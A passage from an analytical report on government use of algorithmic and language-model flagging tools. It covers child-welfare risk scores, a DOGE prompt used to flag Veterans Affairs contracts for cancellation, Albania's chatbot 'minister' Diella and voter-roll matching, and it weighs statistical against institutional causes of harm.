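Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. No agency could legally do this, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. The researchers made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, for example that children whom only the workers had chosen to investigate would have been just as well off without a visit. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone in most scenarios, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

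The evidence against automation is stronger on equity. Relying on the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers made without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to those children. Workers were therefore correcting some of the score's effects, though using the score may also have corrected some effects of the workers' own judgment.

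### The dispute over Allegheny

Researchers found a similar pattern in Allegheny. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculates that if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated as high risk between 2016 and 2018, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

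The workers' overrides made the outcome more equal than the score alone would have. But the comparison exaggerates the tool's role in practice, because the county never meant it to decide alone. The hypothetical rule would also have led to more investigations overall. The comparison also doesn't show whether the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it. The researchers first found that it was, by 4.5 percentage points. After the county sent corrected data, they found the tool 2 points less accurate and concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate.

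Workers can also notice when a score is wrong. For a time, a technical fault made Allegheny's tool display some incorrect scores. According to an abstract reposted by The Talking Machines, decisions generally moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but screeners were less likely to follow scores the fault had distorted.

It is less clear whether the tool narrowed racial gaps in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared nearly 80,000 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Beforehand, the gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black children and those involving white children was 10.9 percentage points, and they estimate that the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. The effect was largest among reports with the highest scores, which are investigated by default. The overall gap later widened again, but the reduction among high-risk reports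 lasted. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool. Without random assignment, they also cannot rule out every other cause. In the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues, which count children over a shorter period, the gap shrank by less than one point.

NCCPR (2019), a campaign group that opposes needless removals of children, argues that narrowing the racial gap by drawing more white children into the system is no success. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool mainly increased investigations of the highest-scoring families, but they reply that errors fell for both white and Black children. Cases in which the county did not investigate and a child entered foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. These results are encouraging, but they rely on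 child protection's own decisions to define an error.

Critics also object to the records used to calculate the scores. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI failures, summarises an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found Allegheny's tool gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. A family that relies on public services appears in more of these records than one that pays for private care, so a model may treat signs of poverty or disability as signs of danger. The Douglas County tool used data on eligibility for public benefits. It left out disability, which removed the most direct form of this problem, but the simulation still showed that the score affected low-income families more.

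The county replies that the score supports professional judgement rather than replacing it. It also cites an independent ethical review, which considered the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. In October 2026 the county's website still said the tool was in use. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 survey in which 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare, but Oregon dropped its own in 2022.

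### How far the result carries

The Colorado score suited its task unusually well. The agency could investigate only some of the reported families, so workers had to rank them somehow even without software, and an imperfect ranking can help with that choice. Such a ranking would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular voter is a citizen, because that is a question of fact and does not depend on how the voter compares with others.

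The workers also had the new allegation, which they knew the model lacked. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the software turned an annual income into a debt without anyone examining the case. The Colorado county withheld the scores of a random half of families before making scores available for all of them, and the researchers measured success with hospital records that neither the model nor the social workers had produced. Amsterdam had no such independent measure for its welfare applicants, because its own investigators decided which flags were correct.

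Even for child protection, the result comes from a single county that was 92% white and richer than the national average, where teams made the decisions together. Hospital records also don't measure the distress that an unnecessary investigation causes a family, although the tool did not increase the number of investigations. Allegheny investigates high-scoring families by default, whereas workers in the trial could disregard any score. Grimon and Mills looked at whether such a default would have helped in Colorado. When workers did not have the tool, the highest-scoring children they left uninvestigated later suffered far more harm than average. Most of that excess disappeared when workers had the tool, so mandatory investigations would probably have added little.

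## Language models in public spending decisions

Researchers could check the Colorado risk score against what later happened to the children. But officials can ask a language model almost any question, including questions with no agreed answer. In March 2025 a programmer asked one which contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could do without. That September, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot would join his cabinet and oversee procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work.

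### What the contract tool read

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, got help from Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). He had founded an e-commerce company but had no experience in health care or government. ProPublica (2025), an investigative newsroom that obtained his code, reports that he used AI to help write a tool for reviewing contracts and finished a first version on his second day. The tool labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE" if it classified them as inessential.

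*DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the prompt, the written instructions that the program sent to the model. The program used only the first 10,000 characters of each document. ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, but it is closer to 1,700 at six characters per word, including spaces.

The model then processed this text twice. On the first pass, it had to extract ten items, such as the vendor's name and the contract's total value. On the second, it received the same opening pages with a list of criteria and had to classify the contract as munchable or not. The prompt included no explanation of how the VA operates or which services federal law requires.

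The opening pages of these contracts contained little more than summary information. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

The first pass produced the most obvious mistakes. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the program had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. Those values would total about $37 billion, and anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure repeatedly. The correct amounts were available in USASpending, a public database, so this step did not need a language model. Lavingia says VA staff later corrected the errors.

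### How the prompt defined an unnecessary contract

The criteria ranked contracts by how far removed they were from patient care. Level 0 was direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work VA staff could not take over. The model was supposed to spare both levels and flag anything at "Level 2+", described as "multiple layers removed from veterans care", along with any service that VA employees could easily provide. The prompt also told the model to flag "soft services", such as data management, and to spare 17 kinds of audit and inspection.

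These rules gave the model grounds to flag contracts for the VA's internet connections. Its output described internet service as several layers removed from clinical care and as something staff could probably provide. The first point is true, but a modern hospital cannot treat patients for long without a network. The instruction used a service's distance from clinical care as a proxy for whether care depends on it.

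Some of the rules also contradicted each other. The prompt instructed the model not to flag "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but to flag "healthcare technology management", which is the hospital term for maintaining medical equipment. A contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, could have fallen under either rule. The model found none of the basic information about this contract and filled every field with "not found", but still flagged it for lack of evidence of direct clinical support. The published parts of the prompt allowed the answer "N/A" for a contract modification but included no answer for cases with too little information to decide.

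In other cases the model did not follow clear instructions. It flagged many audit and compliance contracts as soft services despite the list of exceptions. Its output for one contract described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and then recommended cancellation.

Many of the flags depended on a judgement about which work the VA should do itself, which could not be checked against the contracts. The prompt classed call centres, recruitment and basic computer support as work to bring in-house, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts on such grounds. Cary Coglianese, who studies government use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that outside firms provide these services more cheaply and that taking them over could draw staff away from patients. The VA also had a hiring freeze and a goal of cutting about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs.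 Lavingia acknowledged that some of the work might be better left to contractors.

The list of soft services also included support for the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded care and benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. Other lines of the prompt marked diversity and climate programmes for cancellation. An elected administration can choose to spend less on these things, but that is a policy choice, and here it was a few lines in a programmer's prompt. If the programmer had instructed the same model to check whether a hospital could run for a week without the service, it would probably not have marked the internet contracts for cancellation from the same pages.

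The revisions pushed the tool towards flagging more contracts. One part of the prompt gave clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and every one that ProPublica found dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Revising the prompt in this way has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a contract, and the prompt shows no similar effort to reduce the number flagged wrongly.

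Others have calculated the precision of voter checks, but nobody can do so for this tool because no record shows whether a contract is necessary. An auditor could still measure how often the model extracted the right value, or how often experienced contracting officers agreed with its flags. If the officers also disagreed with each other, that would suggest the criteria were too vague for anyone to apply.

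### What people checked before contracts ended

Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that the department ended none of them "without human review". He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He said the VA was examining all 76,000 of its contracts and would have a contingency plan before cancelling services to veterans or work it could not do itself. He called the review a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia had published the code with the approval of Elon Musk, who ran DOGE at the time. This gave contractors more information than they usually get about a budget cut, because they could read the criteria, and some wrote to Lavingia with questions.

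It is harder to find out what the reviewers did. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to end, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters, or about 40 words. This shows that the department had recently treated a very brief exchange as a review, but not how anyone reviewed Lavingia's list.

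The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA said it had ended nearly 600 overall. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen contracts were in both groups. One paid for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The overlap does not prove that the flags caused the cancellations. The department had not released a full list, so it is unclear whether reviewers rejected nearly all of the flags or accepted hundreds.

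Lavingia argued that nobody could review 76,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. It was impossible for one newcomer working alone. If each contract took an hour, though, 475 people could have reviewed them all in four working weeks. That would have been a heavy burden, but a department of nearly half a million employees could have found the staff, and many of its contracting officers already knew the contracts.

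ProPublica later reported that two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, had asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and the use of AI. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's "stonewalling" gave no reason to be confident that anyone had properly checked the contracts. The VA declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

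### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's computer systems, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

In spring 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that AI would power 95% of the procurement process and remove human contact from nearly every stage. Tirfax News quotes him as expecting the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026. On 11 September 2025 he presented Diella, an AI system, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, a post that EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, describes as overseeing public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

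Corruption is a problem in Albanian procurement. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures of 30 former senior officials prosecuted and ten convicted in corruption cases. Software can help by recording who handled a bid and applying the same criteria to every bidder.

A week after the announcement, the government showed parliament a video of the avatar in traditional dress. The video presented Diella as "not here to replace people, but to help them", Fortune (2025) reported. Opposition members protested and walked out. In DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, said Rama had created "a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of his programme.

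In October 2025, the chatbot Diella was still giving simple answers on e-Albania, and DW found no evidence that it had a real part in decisions. The government had not disclosed the system's training data, its code or how people supervised it. Five months after Diella's appointment, Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, still described it as a chatbot working within set limits.

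Brojka made enquiries and understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement. Rama still calls the planned system Diella. An award or newspaper story about "Diella" may therefore refer to either the existing chatbot or the planned procurement software, which has yet to be built.

### Who is answerable for Diella

Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to DW, and the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. Asked whether the appointment was constitutional, President Bajram Begaj avoided calling it a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. Article 2 of the decree makes the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation. AI World dates the decree to 12 September, but Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics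 for a decade*, dates it to 19 September.

Rama is therefore politically responsible for the system, but it is less clear who would be liable if the software wrongly rejected a company's bid. Parliament amended the procurement law in 2024 to allow AI in drafting tender documents, supporting electronic auctions and monitoring contracts. Brojka points out that the amendments do not specify how officials should monitor such a system or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. The amendments also provide for software that automatically freezes and unfreezes a tender after a complaint, so a company that blamed the AI system for its rejection could depend on this software to stop the contract going to a rival.

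*Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency in November 2026, summarised Rama's new procurement model. Technology would support every stage, but decision-making would "remain human". This limit is sensible, and very different from the original promise to remove people from the process. It would also simplify accountability, as long as the official who signs an award can see the reasons for the software's recommendation and has time to reject it.

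### Procurement plans by late 2026

In December 2025 a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials, as prosecutors investigated suspected corruption in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. On Diella's first anniversary the agency was still under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations are against people and do not concern the chatbot's output. They matter for procurement because whoever buys and configures the software gains some of the influence that tender committees lose.

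A scorer that cannot be bribed might do little to prevent corruption in a tender. In an invented example, a ministry awards up to 60 points for price and 40 for having done similar work for the same ministry. Firm A, which has done such work, bids €1.2 million, and Firm B, which has not, bids €1 million. The lower bid gets all 60 points for price, and the other gets 60 × 1.0/1.2 = 50. Firm A wins by 90 points to 60 and costs the state 20% more. If an official chose the second criterion to favour Firm A, a model that scores both bids perfectly will still produce the result the official wanted.

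Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders could learn to favor companies that won through hidden corruption, and could make those preferences look legitimate. She recommends removing suspect tenders from the data first, but this would not remove the cases that investigators have missed.

Rama said in November 2026 the government was ready to start building the new electronic system, which he had earlier expected to be working by the end of that year. He said Diella would gather a company's details from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents. It would also oversee technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. In an undated announcement from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is autumn of the following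 year, probably 2027. The public broadcaster reported that a second assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

Rama also defended the existing system, saying that contracts negotiated without an open call had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year, and that 23% of Albanian tenders attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. If these figures are right, Albania made considerable progress with ordinary rules and electronic tendering before any AI system evaluated a bid. However, a low share of single-bid tenders does not rule out collusion, because companies can agree on who will win and submit other bids that are meant to lose.

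Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the chatbot uses, has also sued, seeking €1 million from the government and others. She says she agreed to the use of her face and voice only on e-Albania and only for one year. The government says the claim has no basis.

### Drafting and casework

Governments mostly use AI for more routine parts of procurement. Brojka cites a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, in which 54% of the AI models used in procurement supported planning before a tender and 31% supported the tender itself. Romania uses AI to find and convert legal documents for procurement offices. Not all of these systems are language models, but language models are good at finding and summarising documents.

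Albania also uses AI to translate its laws and align them with those of the EU, which it hopes to join. Brojka lists this as an existing use in her May 2026 paper and says the government introduced it without much public scrutiny. The work is easier to check than a list of unnecessary contracts, because a lawyer can compare each Albanian clause with the EU text it is meant to match. An error could still affect many people if it became law. Albania also plans to give 83 members of parliament their own AI assistants to transcribe sessions and suggest responses in debates. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault reports that the government expected them by the end of 2026.

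The VA has considered automating casework too. In a March 2025 email, a senior official wrote that the department received more than 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide each one. A small pilot had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and the department wanted to raise that to 30% and beyond. Veterans have a strong interest in faster decisions, but the email, as quoted by ProPublica, does not give the pilot's error rate or say how much of the work involved a language model. Software that only assembled the medical evidence would carry less risk than software that refused claims.

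### What stronger models can fix

Lavingia wrote his tool with a language model that was already old, and models have improved greatly since then. The table separates the problems that a better model would reduce from those that need an official's decision. This division is based on how each error arose, not on a new test with the same contracts.

| Problem | Effect of a stronger model | What else it would take |
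|---|---|---|
| Wrong contract values | Far fewer misreadings | Taking the amounts from the public database |
| Judging a contract by its opening pages | Can read the whole document | A program that supplies the current version |
| Flagging audits the prompt had exempted | Follows long instructions more reliably | Checking a sample of the results |
| Conflicting rules on equipment maintenance | More likely to notice the conflict | An official who decides which rule applies |
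| Treating outside services as dispensable | Little, if the instruction stays the same | A policy decision by someone answerable for it |
| Tender criteria written to favour one firm | May spot unusual criteria | An independent body that can stop the tender |

Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracts at the US Treasury, called AI "absolutely the wrong tool" for the VA's review because it gives convincing answers that are often wrong. That objection carries less weight with current models. He also doubted that a language model without specialised training could judge whether a maintenance price was reasonable. A current model could make a useful comparison if it had access to prices from similar contracts, but Lavingia's program gave its model only the first few pages of the contract under review.

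A stronger model might also have flagged that it was unclear whether ceiling lifts counted as critical equipment or as technology management. But Lavingia's program processed thousands of documents in a batch and had no step for sending such a question to anyone at the VA.

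## Which failures were statistical and which were institutional

A failure is statistical to the extent that better data or a better model would have prevented the harm under the same procedures, and institutional to the extent that better procedures would have prevented it even if the tool had produced the same flags. Most of the seven cases were both, with some of the harm coming from the tool and some from what officials did with it. At the VA, for example, a stronger language model would have misread fewer contracts, but the department would still have lacked a person to settle unclear cases.

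### The governance argument

The claim that these failures come from governance rests on four premises:

1. Every tool that flags people is sometimes wrong.
2. Whether an official should act on a flag depends on how bad a wrongful action is compared with a missed case.
3. The tool's data do not contain those costs.
4. The harm from a wrong flag depends on whether the person receives notice, who has the authority to act, and how quickly someone can correct the mistake.

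Nobody can tell from an error rate alone whether a tool is safe to use. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2025) writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Companies that sell hiring software, for instance, advertise that it has passed bias audits, although as far as he knows none has let outsiders test whether it can pick good workers. He also describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human decision.

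The premises do not support a conclusion that strong. Error rates still matter if harm depends on both procedure and how many people the tool wrongly flags. Although a voter roll does not record how bad it is to lose a vote, researchers can study such harms in other ways. In a survey that Narayanan cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk score could identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

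### When a flag is enough to act on

The second premise leads to a simple rule. Suppose a flag has a probability *p* of being right. Let *W* be the cost of acting against someone the tool has wrongly flagged, and *M* the cost of leaving a real case alone. If the official acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If the official does nothing, it is *pM*. Acting is therefore better only if:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{W}{M}$$

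*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives an equivalent threshold for deciding whether to offer a donated kidney outside the usual order of patients, and considers seven cost ratios instead of assuming one is correct.

The precision *p* of SAVE's flags was at most 0.78 in the four jurisdictions that the Bipartisan Policy Center studied, so the left side of the rule is at most about 3.5. Removing voters on the flag alone is justified only if wrongly removing a citizen is less than about 3.5 times as bad as leaving a noncitizen on the roll. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad could accept removal without a check, but someone who thinks wrongful removal is ten times as bad would need a precision above 91%.

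| Flag | Precision | Acting on it alone requires *W*/*M* below |
|---|---|---|
| SAVE, four jurisdictions | at most 78% | 3.5 |
| West Bengal's discrepancy flags | at most about 24% | 0.32 |
| SAVE, flagged people in Maricopa County who had voted | 13% | 0.15 |
| Crosscheck pairs in Iowa with two votes, taken as double voting | 0.5% | 0.005 |

According to Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026), SAVE flagged 137 registrants in Maricopa County, Arizona, and the county attorney investigated the 60 who had a voting record. Fifty-two were citizens and eight were not. Removing all 60 without a check would be justified only if leaving a noncitizen on the rolls were at least 6.5 times as bad as removing a citizen. The share of noncitizens among all 137 could be higher, because people who have voted are probably more likely to be citizens, but it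 would be only 62% even if the other 77 were all noncitizens.

Texas referred 117 cases of potential noncitizen voting to its attorney general after counties investigated the 2,724 registrations SAVE had flagged. Dividing 117 by 2,724 does not give SAVE's precision, because a noncitizen can be registered without ever voting.

Average precision can also mislead an official about one person. A flag that follows a manual review of someone's immigration file is probably right more often than one based only on an old Social Security code. The rule works better if the office estimates *p* separately for each kind of flag.

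The cost ratio varies even more between uses. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites an estimate from bankruptcy prediction that missing one insolvent company is about as costly as 35 false alarms. An auditor with those costs should act on any warning with more than a 2.8% chance of being right. If nobody can estimate the ratio, the paper suggests asking which of several concrete outcomes is worse. For example, an election office could ask whether it would rather wrongly remove five citizens from the roll or leave ten noncitizens on it. If it would rather leave the ten noncitizens, it considers a wrongful removal more than twice as bad as a missed case.

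Officials usually have a third option, which is to check the flag first. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) uses a 1922 model in which an intervention costs the same whether or not it was needed, as a file check does. A check that costs *k* and always finds the right answer is better than immediate removal when *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*, and better than ignoring the flag when *k* is less than *pM*.

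If 78% of flags are correct, spending fifteen minutes checking each one is better than removing people immediately, provided that wrongly removing a citizen is worse than wasting about 68 minutes of a clerk's time. Few people would dispute that, so an office that can check its flags does not need to decide whether a wrongful removal is two or ten times as bad as a missed case. This calculation assumes that the office has enough clerks and that its files show whether each flag is correct.

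### The case for better data

Blackwell and Vallante (2025) take the rival view that better identifiers and fresher data would remove most errors before an official had to make a judgment. They wrote *Finish the Fight* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. They argue that election offices still depend on tools from 1993. The postal file of address changes includes only people who report a move, and the federal death file often omits recent deaths. Lenders already rely on credit bureaus and other commercial sources, which update their records continuously.

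Federal pilots with the credit bureau Experian found a more recent address for 7% to 22% of registrants, compared with 2% to 7% for the postal file. Orange County, California, began using Experian's data in 2010. Over eight years, the county found 401,000 address conflicts and sent postcards to the voters, more than 74,000 of whom confirmed they had moved away.

These results show that commercial data produce more leads, but not how many are correct. Fewer than one in five of Orange County's conflicts ended in a confirmed move out of the area, and the others could include local moves, unanswered postcards and mistakes. West Virginia also wrote to the 16,000 voters its Experian pilot flagged, and a quarter of the letters came back undeliverable. The institute's own examples therefore combine new data with the older safeguard of asking the voter.

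Engineers make a related argument for better record linkage software. Jeff Jonas, a data scientist, built such software for ERIC, and member states generally reported few false positives, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Another use for A.I*, published before the 2018 midterms. But members also had to follow ERIC's rules on contacting voters, and David Becker, who helped found ERIC, said it would have become "another politicized tool" without those rules. ERIC adopted the software and the rules together, so its record cannot show which was responsible for its success.

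*The 'SAVE' Tool Could Disenfranchise U.S. Citizens* (Swift and Huang, 2025) distinguishes links to a stranger's record from outdated entries. Better matching prevents only the wrong links, but outdated entries caused SAVE's best-documented errors. USCIS told PolitiFact that SAVE does not have access to all the data that could show whether someone is a citizen.

The strongest argument for better data is the need to keep those records current. More than 7.9 million people became US citizens in the decade before Swift and Huang wrote. If each naturalisation automatically updated the person's Social Security record, most of the known wrong flags would disappear, and those citizens would never receive a letter. Better procedures alone cannot achieve this, because even an office that follows them has to spend time on every wrong flag, and sometimes the voter does too.

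### Changing the procedure, then the tool

If the governance argument is right, the same flags should do more harm under one procedure than another. Wisconsin provides the clearest test because it used nearly the same list of suspected movers in February and April 2018, but in April it made voting much easier for people who had been wrongly flagged.

SAVE's flags also had different effects in Missouri, which barred flagged voters before checking them, and in Texas, which gave them 30 days to reply. When reporters asked whether barring voters before checking them was a problem, Missouri Secretary of State Denny Hoskins called it a "good point", according to The Texas Tribune. PBS's *Critics fear a midterm purge* describes the case of Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and had been a citizen for more than a decade. He temporarily lost his registration in Denton, Texas, while he waited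 for a new passport.

Texas could have cleared some of these voters without writing to them. Hundreds had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences and keeps copies of citizenship documents. The Texas Tribune reports that state officials sent the flagged names to counties in the autumn of 2025 but did not ask the department to check them until 4 May 2026. The check took about six weeks, and the state elections director then told counties to reinstate voters who had already given proof of citizenship.

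The same investigation did find some noncitizens on the rolls. A few had written on their forms that they were not citizens, but county staff had registered them by mistake. SAVE was useful for finding these errors.

Homeland Security claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Most of them had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the roll (Groves, 2026, *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*). A flag on a pending application calls for a different response from a flag on a registered voter.

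The Texas Tribune reports that SAVE's flags also go to Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation. A citizen may therefore still be investigated even if the county checks the flag carefully.

The same tool can also have different effects in different courts. Narayanan quotes research from Kentucky, where a risk assessment for bail decisions benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. The researchers traced the difference to judges, who relaxed their bail practices more in mostly white rural counties than in racially mixed cities.

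The Iowa data on Crosscheck allow the opposite test, which keeps the procedure the same and improves the tool. Indiana's rule was to cancel the registration with the earlier date. If an office had applied that rule to all 34,900 pairs with known Social Security digits, it would have cancelled about 5,700 registrations that people used to vote legitimately. If the office had first used those digits to exclude pairs belonging to two different people, it would have cancelled 2,542. The better identifier would have prevented about 55% of these cancellations. The rest would have come from the rule itself, which often cancelled the registration that a person used to vote.

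Both sides are therefore partly right, and a formula shows how their proposals combine. If a tool flags *N* people and a share *s* of those it wrongly flags go on to lose something, the number of people harmed is:

$$N \times (1-p) \times s$$

Better data reduce the share of flags that are wrong, and better procedures reduce the share of wrongly flagged people who are harmed. Halving either share does the same amount of good. The number of people checked also matters, and states check far more people with the new SAVE than they did with the old one.

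The three quantities also affect each other. West Bengal's software flagged far more people than officials could check, so even a good administration could not have kept *s* low with any realistic procedure.

| Case | Step that failed | Would a better tool alone have helped? | Would better procedures alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscheck | Flag and decision | Partly, since the date rule would still cancel valid registrations | Yes, if offices asked voters before cancelling |
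| SAVE | Data and decision | Yes, if citizenship records were current | Yes, if states checked their own files first |
| West Bengal | Flag, decision and remedy | Yes, by producing far fewer flags | Partly, because there were too many flags to check |
| Robodebt | Data, decision and remedy | Only with income records for each fortnight | Yes, officers had reviewed such matches before |
| Amsterdam | Flag | Possibly, but the bias changed between versions | Only by limiting the harm |
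| Colorado | None found | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| VA contracts | Data and flag, possibly decision | Partly, by reading contracts correctly | Unclear without records of the reviews |

Better procedures could have prevented most of the harm from Crosscheck, SAVE and Robodebt, even with the same tools. West Bengal needed better procedures and a better tool, and Amsterdam's problem was mainly statistical. The claim that these are failures of governance and not of statistics therefore fits three of the seven cases well.

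### Whether "governance" explains too much

A sceptic could object that governance can explain any failure after the fact, because someone chose the tool that flagged the wrong people or decided not to check its flags. If so, no failure could count against the governance explanation.

The objection defeats a loose version of the governance argument, but not a version with testable predictions. If procedures matter as much as its proponents claim, changing them should change the harm even when the flags stay the same, and improving only the flags should leave much of the harm in place.

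Some of the evidence goes against the argument. Amsterdam tested its model, consulted outsiders and trained its staff, but the pilot produced biased flags. Neither of Wisconsin's procedures would have removed the racial gap in ERIC's flags.

Hindsight is less likely to distort our judgment of a failure when officials had been warned. Government lawyers questioned income averaging before the first Robodebt notice went out. North Carolina's election board concluded in a 2017 audit, quoted by Swift and Huang, that a SAVE match was "not a reliable indicator" that someone was not a citizen. Eight years later, Texas cancelled voter registrations because letters went unanswered.

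Texas's next use of SAVE could test the argument again. If the state compares the list with licence records before contacting anyone, fewer citizens should lose their registrations, even if SAVE is no more accurate. If the number does not fall, the governance explanation would be much weaker.

### The case against predicting individuals

Most of the voter and welfare tools tried to determine whether something was already true, such as whether a person had moved. Scores that predict a person's future raise further problems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments and companies should presume such scores illegitimate. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and then basing a decision about them on that prediction.

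This definition leaves out Crosscheck, SAVE, Robodebt and India's discrepancy rules. Amsterdam's model is a borderline case because it learned from investigators' past judgements, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate category. Allegheny's child-protection score fits the definition and is one of their eight case studies.

They raise seven objections:

- an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision;
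- the model may predict a poor proxy for what officials care about;
- the people it scores may differ from those it learned from;
- social outcomes are hard to predict;
- groups with different base rates will have different errors;
- a proper appeals process uses up the savings from automation;
- people change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues illustrate how these problems combine by imagining a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a predicted risk of accidents. In this state, families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who fail cannot find out why. Wang and colleagues found evidence for all seven objections in each of their eight cases, and they conclude that developers should have to show why their tool is not harmful. However, the evidence is often partial or comes from a similar application. They chose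 the cases for their importance, so the pattern may not hold for every predictive tool.

Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives have faults too. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang point out that hand-written eligibility rules are crude and that officials rarely test them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the use of a risk score in bail decisions and estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Wang and colleagues answer that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning, and that prediction alone can solve few policy problems.

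The Colorado trial is a better reply because it addresses the objection that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. Its result is uncertain, but it is the kind of evidence Wang and colleagues ask developers to provide. The workers also still made the decisions, so the tool was further from pure predictive optimization.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions. The experiment found no sign that arbitrary choices in building a model systematically determined what happened to applicants. The paper notes that this answers only one part of the critique, and that models trained on past admissions may still reproduce old disadvantages.

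*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that a blanket moral distinction between tools that forecast and tools that diagnose is too crude, and that relying on predictions does not automatically disrespect people's ability to choose. SAVE supports this point because it is used to check a person's current citizenship but can rely on an outdated citizenship code. A tool that does not account for what someone has done since the data were recorded can be unfair whether or not it predicts anything.

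Zezulka and Genin (2025) propose a different standard, under which a prediction used to allocate public goods must be a reason for action that people broadly accept. Allegheny's score might not meet it. A parent who would accept several confirmed reports of neglect as a reason for an investigation might find it harder to accept a number calculated from hundreds of records.

### Accurate predictions that change little

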